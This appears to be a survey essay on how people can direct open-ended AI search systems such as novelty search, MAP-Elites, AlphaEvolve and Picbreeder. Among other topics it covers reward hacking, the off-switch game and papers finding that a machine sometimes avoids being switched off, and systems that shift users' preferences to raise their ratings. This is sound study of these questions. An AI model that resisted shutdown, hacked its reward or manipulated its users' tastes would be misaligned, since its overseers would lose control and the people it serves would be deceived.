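# Human direction of open-ended AI systems that have no fixed objective

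## Open-ended systems and the problem of directing them

An open-ended AI system keeps producing new things without a final target to optimise. These things, which researchers call artefacts, can be images, programs, theorems, robot designs, skills or research ideas. In most machine learning, by contrast, an engineer defines a measure of success, and training adjusts the system until the measure stops improving. Research on open-endedness began in artificial life, a field that studies what evolves in simulated worlds. It has since spread into mainstream AI, largely because biological evolution, science and technology all seem to advance without anyone specifying the end result. Directing such a system means influencing what it produces next. This is difficult because the more exactly a person specifies the result, the less room the system has to produce something nobody thought of.

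The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), a self-modifying coding system, is a useful example because its operators' decisions are easy to identify. They began with a single coding agent, a language model inside a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. They had the agent rewrite that program, tested the new version on coding tasks, stored it, and repeated the cycle 80 times. The score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of tasks in existing software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. Current models score much higher, but the division of labour between the operators and the system is still instructive.

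Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmark, the language model (which stayed frozen throughout), the rule for picking which agent to modify next and the test for deciding which agents to store. The agents could not alter any of these, but they chose the modifications themselves. Each agent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts, then proposed a feature and wrote it. In this way the agents produced better editing tools, ways of managing long contexts and a form of peer review. The researchers could not know in advance which stored agents would lead to improvements, because an agent can do so long after it is stored.

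This system is only partly open-ended, because the benchmark score influences which agents get descendants and so acts as a kind of target. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system with less guidance. It explores datasets without being given a research question and looks for Bayesian surprise, a measure of how far new evidence shifts a prior belief.

### The search loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine runs a loop that many open-ended systems share in some form. The system keeps an archive of past artefacts. It picks one or more parents from the archive, varies them to make new artefacts, evaluates the results and adds those that pass some test to the archive. Then it repeats the process.

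In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score, falls with the number of children it already has, and never reaches zero. A new agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if its score is mediocre. This lenient rule protects stepping stones, which are artefacts that lead to a valuable one without resembling it. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, in which every agent built on the most recent one, and it did worse.

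Newer systems keep the same loop but change its parts. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) selects a group of parents at a time, ranking candidates by both performance and distance from their nearest neighbours in the archive. The group then pools its experience to produce offspring. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "evaluate-and-select" for the common practice of letting task results influence which agents or lineages survive. It explores whether coding agents can decide what to carry forward without such tests.

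A person can step in at any point in this loop. They can choose parents by hand, as visitors to the picture-breeding website Picbreeder did. They can also change how the system makes variants, write the evaluation, or decide what the archive keeps. Evaluation is the difficult part, because it is unclear what to evaluate for without a final goal.

### Novelty search and quality diversity

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed judging candidates only by how different they are from those already found. They argue that measuring closeness to a goal often fails to reward the stepping stones that lead to it. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart doesn't free them and escaping starts with pushing them together.

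Novelty search therefore rewards an artefact for behaving unlike anything the search has found so far. The designer chooses a way to describe behaviour and a distance, dist, between two behaviours. The novelty of an artefact $x$ is the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$. If $\rho(x)$ exceeds a set threshold, $x$ enters the archive permanently, and later candidates near it receive less reward.

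In a simple example, a two-legged robot's behaviour is described by where it ends up along a line, $k$ is 2, and the archive holds robots that ended 0, 1 and 2 metres from the start. A robot that ends at 2.2 metres is 0.2 and 1.2 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is the average of these distances, 0.7. A robot that ends at 6 metres scores 4.5. One that ends 6 metres behind the start scores 6.5, the highest of the three, even though it went the wrong way, which the algorithm does not take into account.

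Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search is not the aimless wandering it appears to be. First, a random walk can return to old behaviours, whereas novelty search gives low scores to behaviours similar to those in its archive. Second, they argue that many tasks have a manageable number of distinct behaviours, because physics and the robot's body limit what it can do even where the number of possible controllers is infinite. Once the search has found a few ways of falling over, the only way to do something new is to stay upright for longer. On their maze and walking tasks, novelty search did better than search for the goal itself. However, the second argument depends on a small space of behaviours, which not every domain has.

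Quality diversity, the search for many different artefacts that are each good of their kind, restores some of the objective. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first detailed account of one such algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features along which the robots should differ, such as height and weight. The user also decides how finely to divide each feature, which produces a grid. An archive keeps only the fastest robot found so far in each cell. In each round, the algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of its robot, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The copy goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.

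With two heights and two weights the grid has four cells. A short run, with invented speeds, might go like this:

| Round | What happens | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Three random robots: two short and light (speeds 2 and 3), one tall and heavy (speed 1) | 3 | empty | empty | 1 |
| 1 | The tall, heavy robot yields a tall, light one of speed 0.5 | 3 | empty | 0.5 | 1 |
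| 2 | The tall, light robot yields a short, light one of speed 4 | 4 | empty | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | The short, light robot yields a tall, heavy one of speed 0.8 | 4 | empty | 0.5 | 1 |

Round 1 keeps the slowest robot in the archive because no other robot there is tall and light. In round 2, that robot produces a descendant faster than any found before. A search that kept only the fastest robot would have deleted the parent. In round 3, the new robot is slower than the occupant of its cell, so the search discards it. The short, heavy cell stays empty, and an operator looking at the map cannot tell whether such a robot is physically impossible or the search failed to find one.

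MAP-Elites lets a person decide more than novelty search does, but it also requires the user to know which features are interesting before the search begins. A user who defines the grid by height and weight may get no variety in how the robots grip things, or in any other feature left out of the grid.

### A definition, and two televisions

Neither algorithm settles what it means for a system to remain open-ended. Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, defined a process as open-ended if it produces, from time to time and without end, elements that an observer considers novel. The observer can be a person or a model. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defined "novel" precisely and added a second condition, that the observer can learn from earlier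 artefacts.

Imagine the observer watching artefacts arrive one by one and trying to predict later ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the loss, meaning the error in the observer's prediction of artefact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment $t$. For every later artefact there is a still later one that this frozen observer would, on average, predict worse. The system is learnable if

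$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Here the artefact stays fixed, and the observer's expected error must fall each time they see more of the history before it. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if both conditions hold. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student reading a laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict.

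Two examples of television static show that unpredictability alone does not make a system open-ended. Suppose first that the screen shows uniform random noise. Once the observer has learned the distribution that the noise comes from, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the static fails the novelty condition. Now suppose that a remote control periodically switches the set to an arbitrary new distribution. The observer may keep finding novelty, because each new channel may be a surprise. But past channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not reduce the observer's prediction error, and the static fails the learnability condition.

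The problem also occurs in practice. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose only reward was their own prediction error, so the agents sought out whatever they could not yet predict. This worked surprisingly well in many video games. But in a 3D maze where the agent controlled a television, it could use the television to reward itself without making progress. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) instead reward the *fall* in prediction error from one round of learning to the next. Static produces no such fall, so the agent stops being rewarded for watching it. Their agent explored more of a noisy maze and scored higher on Atari games than the methods they compared it with. Their reward is close to the learnability condition expressed as a training signal.

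Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in a Go program trained by self-play, while an average human player would at some point stop being able to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues count AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which novelty levels off because the task space and the agent's network are too limited. Building credibly open-ended artificial systems is still an unsolved problem, according to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which reruns Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people.

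The definition has no separate term for interestingness, meaning how far an artefact seems worth pursuing beyond being new or correct. Hughes and colleagues build it into the observer's loss function. In their account, the interesting parts of an artefact are those the observer chooses to learn about, as a student studies a paper's method and ignores its font. This is formally neat but less helpful to an operator, because few people could write down such a loss function for images or theorems.

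Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise another objection. An agent can go on producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose to measure useful information instead. The bit-equivalent of a reward level $\rho$ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to choose actions that earn $\rho$ on average:

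$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $A$ for the action, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for its average reward and $I$ for mutual information. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its rewards grow linearly with time. A row of slot machines of fixed length is not open-ended, however large the rewards, because identifying a machine takes only a bounded amount of information. The objection is fair, since neither of the two earlier formulas includes capability. But the remedy needs a reward, which the operator of a system without an objective cannot supply.

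Hughes and colleagues also assume that the observer cannot intervene on the system, which causes more trouble for anyone who wants to direct it. Their observer only watches and predicts, whereas a director chooses parents, scores artefacts and discards some of them, and so helps produce the sequence being judged. If the director keeps only what looks familiar, later artefacts become predictable and novelty ends. If the director's choices follow no pattern, the history no longer helps the observer predict what comes next. Hughes and colleagues use the term "proxy observer" for a model whose judgements feed back into the system, because it is no longer outside that system. By the same reasoning, a person who directs the system is not outside it either, so any test of open-endedness under direction has to treat the person and the machine as one system.

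### Three levels of incentive

People tend to conflate three things as an open-ended system's "goal", and a director could be changing any of them. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish them in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. The *ideal objective* is what the designer hopes for, including safety. The *explicit incentive* is the selection pressure programmed into the search. If the artefacts are themselves agents that can learn, *agent incentives* are whatever those agents come to pursue.

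In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive nearly always translates the ideal objective directly. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about which pressures will produce what the designer wants. A designer who hopes for a walking robot might, for instance, program a reward for ending up somewhere new.

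Ecoffet and colleagues consider biological evolution as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, yet it produced human intelligence. Human desires then diverged from that incentive. Hunger helped people survive when food was scarce, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

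AI safety research usually treats a gap between what an agent pursues and what its designers programmed as a fault. Ecoffet and colleagues are less sure. They think nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including justice and creativity, exists because people departed from the evolutionary imperative to reproduce, and that the designer of an open-ended system might even want its agents to depart from the explicit incentive. The human example is limited support for this, because it shows only that those who depart can judge the result to be good, and evolution had no operator who could be harmed by the departure.

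Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy or an organisation that allocates research funds, because many steps separate the designer's decisions from the results. A product designer can check the result against a specification, but a regulator only sets rules and conditions under which others decide what to make. Rules that are too strict stifle discovery, as would happen if a central agency told every scientist what to work on and whom to share it with, while rules that are too loose allow harmful discoveries, such as better biological weapons.

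Ecoffet and colleagues describe biological cases in which this kind of control succeeded and others in which it failed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and, in about 30 generations, produced tame foxes. But an attempt to raise honey production resulted in "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without affecting the problem they were meant to solve. The dog and fox breeders selected repeatedly among the animals they had, while the people who released the toads changed one part of an ecology and then left it alone. These few cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that repeatedly selecting among a system's products directs it better than changing its conditions once. Ecoffet and colleagues also propose an experiment in which a trained controller would convert a fully specified ideal objective into explicit incentives. They concede that specifying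 the objective would still be hard.

### The direction problem

Hughes and colleagues find no ready way to guide an open-ended system, even on the generous assumption that people understand its artefacts well enough to give informed feedback. The designer of a single agent trained by reward can guide it by changing the reward, but an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to change, and it is unpredictable by design. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add that without a fixed reward, observers also lose a basis for forecasting, since they can no longer expect behaviour that earns a high reward to be more likely than behaviour that earns a low one.

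According to Hughes and colleagues, a full solution must accept direction, stay open-ended under that direction, and "actively raise unexpected and possibly important artifacts to the user's attention". They call the question of how to keep a directed system open-ended for any objective at all "an open problem". A system that only follows requests would not meet the last demand, because people can ask only for what they have seen or can imagine. It would not show them the most valuable item in a large archive if that item resembled nothing anyone had requested.

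Direction matters for usefulness as well as safety. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a sufficiently broad domain, such as all of mathematics, all proteins or everything one can do on a computer, an open-ended system may concentrate on obscure theorems, useless proteins or a few computer applications. Their formulas allow this. An endless series of theorems, each harder to predict than the last and easier to follow after reading the earlier ones, could meet both conditions and still concern a subject no mathematician cares about, unless the observer's loss happened to rule it out.

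Lehman and Stanley's reassurance about novelty search is also weaker here. Physics limits what a walking robot can do, but the supply of new true statements has no comparable limit. Mouret and Clune note that novelty search works poorly when the space of behaviours is very large. A search can miss important things even in a domain as confined as a board game. Hughes and colleagues cite Go programs, modelled on the superhuman AlphaZero, that lost to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

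## Objectives fixed in advance and objectives inferred from people

One way to direct an open-ended system is to give it an objective. An operator can define a score for the search to maximize, or can treat the objective as something people know and the system must learn from them.

A written score can go wrong in two ways. The first is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without producing a useful result because the score measures the wrong thing. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. The second is deception, in which the score describes the goal correctly but improving the score leads the search away from the goal. The term does not imply an intent to mislead. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach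 the goal in a reasonable time, so the same problem can be deceptive for one search method and easy for another.

### Dead ends in a maze

Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze within a fixed time. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest walls, and four more indicated the direction of the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. The NEAT algorithm evolved this network, starting with very simple networks and adding neurons and connections over generations. The mazes contained dead ends that led close to the goal without reaching it.

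The three versions of the algorithm differed only in their reward. One rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, novelty search rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished, and a control rewarded them at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to the goal | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
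| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

In the hard maze, a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it, and rewarding closeness to the goal did no better than rewarding at random. Even in the medium maze, rewarding closeness took about three times as many trials as novelty search (an average of 56,334 versus 18,274).

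Lehman and Stanley built these mazes to be deceptive, so the results show that deception can be severe but are little evidence of how common it is. They described each robot's behaviour by its final position, which is also what the task depends on. To check whether this had helped novelty search, they recorded the robot's position 200 times along the way, a description of 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently. Removing the outer walls harmed novelty search far more, because a robot could then earn novelty indefinitely by wandering into empty space in slightly different directions, without learning anything about mazes. The closeness score did no better without the walls, so an operator who finds that novelty search has failed cannot assume that an objective would have worked.

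Novelty search still needed the goal, because someone had to check each robot against it to know when to stop. An objective can therefore help people recognise a success even when it can't guide the search towards one.

### Looking again for images that people had found by accident

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six images that users had already bred through Picbreeder's open-ended process and made each one the explicit goal of an automated search.

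Each picture comes from a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its brightness. Woolley and Stanley kept Picbreeder's image encoding and its version of NEAT, but replaced the human chooser with a score for similarity to the target. They also searched far more images than a Picbreeder user would, with 150 candidates per generation instead of 15, and up to 30,000 generations. They ran the search 20 times for each target. Figures in brackets describe the original image on Picbreeder.

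| Target | Successful runs, of 20 | Average generations | Average connections in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 (1) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 (12) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 (12) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 | none (5) | none (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 | none (90) | none (75) |
| Skull | 0 | none (74) | none (57) |

The algorithm could produce these images, because it had done so before. The similarity score wasn't obviously at fault either. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the finished shape of the network for the simplest image, leaving only five connection strengths to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

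They attribute this to the skull's ancestors, which are images that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A search that scores images by their resemblance to a skull discards these ancestors, and a more accurate score would discard them sooner. The search instead keeps images that match the target a little better in one patch, then in another. Each improvement adds some structure to the network, which is why even the successful runs ended with networks larger than the originals.

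The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The skull took about 1,100 pictures (74 generations of 15), against 4.5 million in each failed run, but the smaller figure counts only the lineage that happened to end in a skull and leaves out every session on the site that led somewhere else. Woolley and Stanley say that a person who set out to breed the skull from scratch would find it virtually impossible. The experiment therefore shows that resemblance is a poor guide to these images, but not that a search without an objective would reach any particular one. They accept this, and argue that Picbreeder's achievement is its steady supply of interesting images rather than any single image. That is a good defence of open-ended search, but it is little help to an operator who needs one specific thing.

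### What a known target allows

Later work suggests that searching for a known target is less hopeless than it had seemed. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the task of matching images that users had evolved and found that quality diversity far outperformed search guided by the objective alone. This is probably because an image unlike the target competes only with images similar to itself, so it survives long enough to have useful descendants.

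Quality diversity partly answers an objection in Woolley and Stanley (2013), *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, because it applies the objective only within each niche. They accept that mixing novelty with an objective works in some cases, but warn that if the objective penalises necessary steps, even a partial return to it brings back the deception. The choice of niches still limits the search. Mouret (2020), in *Evolving the Behavior of Machines*, notes that a search that sorts robots by their path across the ground could never register that one of them had started to fly. The size of quality diversity's advantage is also uncertain. Beating a single-objective search is an easier test than beating one that pursues several objectives at once, and *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity*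 (2023) points out that few studies make the harder comparison.

Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, does better still. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) converted the skull's network into an equivalent one with regular layers, reset its weights to random values and trained it to reproduce the picture. The result was practically identical to the original. The same training failed on the irregular network shapes that evolution had produced. A search with an objective could therefore reach the skull once someone had supplied a suitable network, although mutation guided by a similarity score could not.

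Kumar and colleagues then looked inside the two networks. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and changing a single weight can widen the skull's mouth or close one eye. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the final output, and changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. This difference doesn't matter if the system only has to produce a skull, but in an open-ended system any artefact may be the starting point for later ones, and variations on the trained copy are mostly useless.

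The comparison does not show that objectives ruin whatever they produce, because the two networks differed in more than whether they had a target. The evolved network grew by mutation, while the copy learned by gradient descent in a network of fixed shape. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* found an intermediate case in a rougher skull bred by vision-language models. Altering single weights changed the image fairly smoothly and kept it looking like a skull, but did not give neat control over the mouth and eyes. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence against blaming objectives in general in *Are UFOs Real?*. They added a second network that rewards the first for having internal patterns simple enough to compress, and gradient descent towards a fixed butterfly image then produced much more regular internals. The fault may therefore lie in objectives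 that score only the output, a problem designers can address.

### Where a reliable score exists

The best case for writing down a score comes from program search. AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, starts with a description of the problem, a simple program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program. It then runs the usual search loop, in which language models make the variations and only the best correct programs enter the archive. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the aim as

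$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} V(p)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible programs and $V$ the evaluator's score. AlphaEvolve has found improvements in data-centre scheduling, chip circuits, matrix multiplication and a range of mathematical problems.

Deception doesn't stop AlphaEvolve, partly because it doesn't only build on its highest-scoring program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that it keeps its programs varied by dividing them into separate populations or by using MAP-Elites, the grid method of quality diversity. AlphaEvolve can also search indirectly. In much of *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evolving programs are themselves search procedures for a mathematical object, so no one has to score half-built objects by their resemblance to a finished one. The language model's edits also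 draw on a great deal of existing code and mathematics, which probably lets it make jumps that random mutation would not.

An evaluator is still necessary, even in newer systems that relax other constraints. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets a coding agent run the search itself, write its own tools and try experiments before submitting anything, but a verifier still scores its submissions. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* notes that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack cheap, clear and reliable evaluators.

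A written objective is also less fixed than its formula suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. After seeing results, they realised what they had failed to ask for and revised the request. In effect, they were learning their own objective as they went, while the system optimised each version as written.

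### Treating the objective as unknown

The alternative is to build that uncertainty into the system, as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) does. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's actions and infers what reward they are pursuing. The cooperative version is a game in which a person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. Such models are also called assistance games.

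At the start, chance draws a parameter $\theta$ that determines what the person values. The person sees $\theta$ and the robot does not, although it knows how likely each value was beforehand. At each step $t$, both observe the state of the world $s_t$, the person takes an action $a^H_t$ and the robot an action $a^R_t$. Both try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

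where $R$ is the shared reward and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot earns nothing for satisfying its own guess about $\theta$. It does well only if the person does, so it has a reason to learn.

The person, in turn, has a reason to choose actions that teach the robot, even when another action is worth slightly more in itself. In an example from the same paper, the two make paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that took this as an expert demonstration would then make 90 staples, for a combined total of 46.92. If the person instead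 makes one of each, and the robot infers that the two items are worth about the same, it makes 50 of each and the combined total is 51.

A person's selection alone does not settle what their objective is. Someone who picks a crescent may like crescents, or may think that this one could develop into something interesting. The two readings would require different next steps.

### Why deferring can pay

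*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applies the idea to human control. A robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the person, $U$. It can act at once and get $U$, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. A person who knows $U$ and chooses well allows the action when $U$ is positive and switches the robot off otherwise, so letting the person decide yields the larger of $U$ and 0.

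The rest follows in two steps. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, the larger of $U$ and 0 is at least $U$ and at least 0. Averaging over everything the robot thinks possible preserves both inequalities, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive or negative, but the person's decision adds no value if the robot is certain of the sign.

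Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields $6 - 8 = -2$ on average, and not acting yields 0. Deferring to a perfect judge yields 6 on average, because the judge allows the action in the good case and blocks it in the bad case.

Now let the judge decide wrongly at a rate $e$ in both cases. The judge approves the good action only with probability $1-e$ and lets the bad one through with probability $e$:

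$$6(1-e) - 8e = 6 - 14e$$

This falls below zero once $e$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Beyond that point it is better to drop the action than to ask.

A tolerance of 43% sounds generous, but it depends on the robot's being quite unsure. Write $G$ for the average gain from the good cases and $L$ for the average loss from the bad ones, each weighted by its probability. Deferring is worth $G - (G+L)e$, and it beats both alternatives only if

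$$e < \frac{\min(G, L)}{G+L}$$

In the example, $G$ is 6 and $L$ is 8. If the probability of the good outcome rises to 0.95, $G$ becomes 9.5, $L$ becomes 1, and the limit drops to about 9.5%. A judge who is wrong one time in ten is now worse than no judge. As the system becomes more confident, people must judge more accurately to be worth consulting, whether or not its confidence is justified.

Two later papers weaken the result further. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a system might not defer because it might not place the value on learning that the model assumes, or might not be certain that the person's response will reveal their actual preferences. Garber and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person has all the information the machine has. They find that even when the person is perfectly rational,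 the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid being switched off. Letting the two communicate never lowers what they can achieve together, but limited communication can make the machine defer less often.

The second paper's setting is typical of open-ended search, where the system may have run thousands of trials on an artefact that its operator has just seen for the first time.

Deferring is only one part of control. Carey and Everitt (2023) define shutdown instructability in *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms*. Roughly, the system must stop when the person tells it to, the person must be in a position to give the instruction whenever it is needed, and stopping must be safe. A system that obeys every instruction can still fail this definition if it leaves its overseer misinformed. An open-ended system might also fail it by producing more than its overseer can look at,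 even if it misleads no one.

### What carries over to open-ended search

Even a perfectly inferred objective can be deceptive. If a system correctly infers that its user wants an image of a skull, and then breeds images by their resemblance to one, it repeats the experiment that failed 20 times out of 20. Learning the objective from people protects against reward hacking, because the system does not take a flawed score as final, but it does not show the system how to reach the goal.

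The person's judgement has the same difficulty. In the off-switch game, $U$ covers everything that follows from the action. Most of a stepping stone's value lies in descendants that don't exist yet, and nobody looking at the doughnut could have predicted that it would lead to the skull. A judge who considers only an artefact's current value will make many errors, mostly by rejecting artefacts worth keeping. These errors compound along a lineage. If a discovery depends on ten ancestors in a row, and a judge wrongly rejects each with probability 0.2, all ten survive only about 11% of the time.

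The model also sets the value of switching off at zero. That is reasonable for a robot about to do something irreversible, but discarding an artefact from an archive can mean losing whatever it would have led to. One remedy is to separate the decision to use an artefact from the decision to keep it, which the game combines, so that a person can refuse to use an artefact and still leave it in the archive as a possible parent. Keeping images has almost no downside, but keeping agents that can act, or designs that would be dangerous if they leaked, carries a risk.

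The other questionable assumption is that $\theta$ stays fixed. Kumar and colleagues describe how a Picbreeder user breeding an image of an egg could see it turn into a teapot and decide to pursue teapots. A model with a fixed $\theta$ might treat the switch as noise, or as evidence that the user had wanted teapots all along.

A defender of assistance games can reply that the user always wanted interesting images and only learned that a teapot was available, so the preference never changed. This works formally, since $\theta$ can describe any pattern of choices, including one that depends on what the user has already seen. But the richer $\theta$ becomes, the less the system learns about it from each choice, and the more it has to rely on its initial assumptions. A $\theta$ that meant "whatever this person will come to find interesting" would be stable but would give the system hardly any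 guidance on what to make next.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explicitly models changing preferences. It treats the person's current reward function as part of the state of the world, so the function can change over time, including through the system's own actions. This raises the question, hidden when $\theta$ is fixed, of which version of the person should judge the outcome.

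Suppose an illustrator rates abstract patterns 5 and faces 3. After a month in which the system shows mostly faces, the illustrator rates patterns 2 and faces 8. The system should have kept to patterns according to the original ratings, but the later ratings favour faces. A system that maximises ratings as they come in can score higher by causing this change. We can't tell from the ratings whether the illustrator has learned to see something in faces or has merely got used to them.

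Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define an AI system's objective when people's preferences change. Each either risks rewarding influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be very useful. Holding people to their original preferences suits open-ended search particularly badly, because people may have to learn to value an important result. Judging by their final preferences is too permissive, because it approves any change that leaves people satisfied.

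Carroll and colleagues also find that limiting how far ahead a system optimises can partly reduce unwanted influence, because a system that optimises only for the next rating gains nothing by changing people's taste to raise later ratings. An evolutionary loop weakens this protection. If images that shift people's taste towards similar images are also chosen more often, they leave more descendants, and the shift continues even though no part of the system plans ahead.

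## People intervening in the search

A person can direct a search without writing down an objective or having a system infer one, by choosing parents, ruling out artefacts, proposing changes or telling the system to wait. An open-ended system can produce artefacts far faster than anyone can look at them, so much of the work on human intervention is about getting more out of each human decision.

### Choosing parents by hand

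In interactive evolution, a person takes the place of the scoring function. The system shows a small population of artefacts, the person picks the ones they like, and the system recombines and mutates these to make the next population. Most programs of this kind follow Richard Dawkins's Biomorphs, in which the user breeds simple computer-drawn figures. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) lists later uses that include jazz improvisation, industrial design and police sketches of faces. The method suits tasks where people recognise a good result when they see it but could not define one in advance. It also lets them change their minds partway through, which a fixed score does not.

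The main limitation is user fatigue. Secretan and colleagues cite Hideyuki Takagi's estimate that one person usually manages 10 to 20 generations. At 15 pictures per generation, a user sees only 300 pictures in 20 generations, which is very few for a large search space. There are about $10^{1{,}444{,}944}$ possible colour pictures of 500 by 400 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. Picbreeder's networks make recognisable pictures more likely by favouring symmetry and repetition, but random networks still don't draw anything recognisable.

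One response is to pool the choices of many people. The Living Image Project, which ran online from September 2006 to November 2007, displayed a single population of images and let each visitor cast up to 25 votes a day. It bred a new generation after every 300 votes. The project collected 8,346 votes and produced 25 generations, barely more than one person manages alone. Voters also could not coordinate, so votes from people who wanted a face and people who wanted a landscape could cancel each other out.

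### Building on other people's images

Picbreeder opened in August 2007 and did not require its users to agree. A user could start from random pictures or from any image another user had published. The program showed 15 pictures at a time, and the user selected between one and 14 as parents. Users could also go back a generation, ask for a new set of children, set the size of mutations, or restrict changes to colour or structure. When satisfied, they published one image.

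Starting from someone else's image is called branching, and an earlier conference paper, also titled *Picbreeder* (2008), presents it as the site's most important feature. Branching copies the image, so the original stays available and any number of people can develop it in different directions. In one case, breeding a landscape from scratch took 40 generations. A branch from it produced a different landscape in 14, because the shoreline, skyline and general layout were already there.

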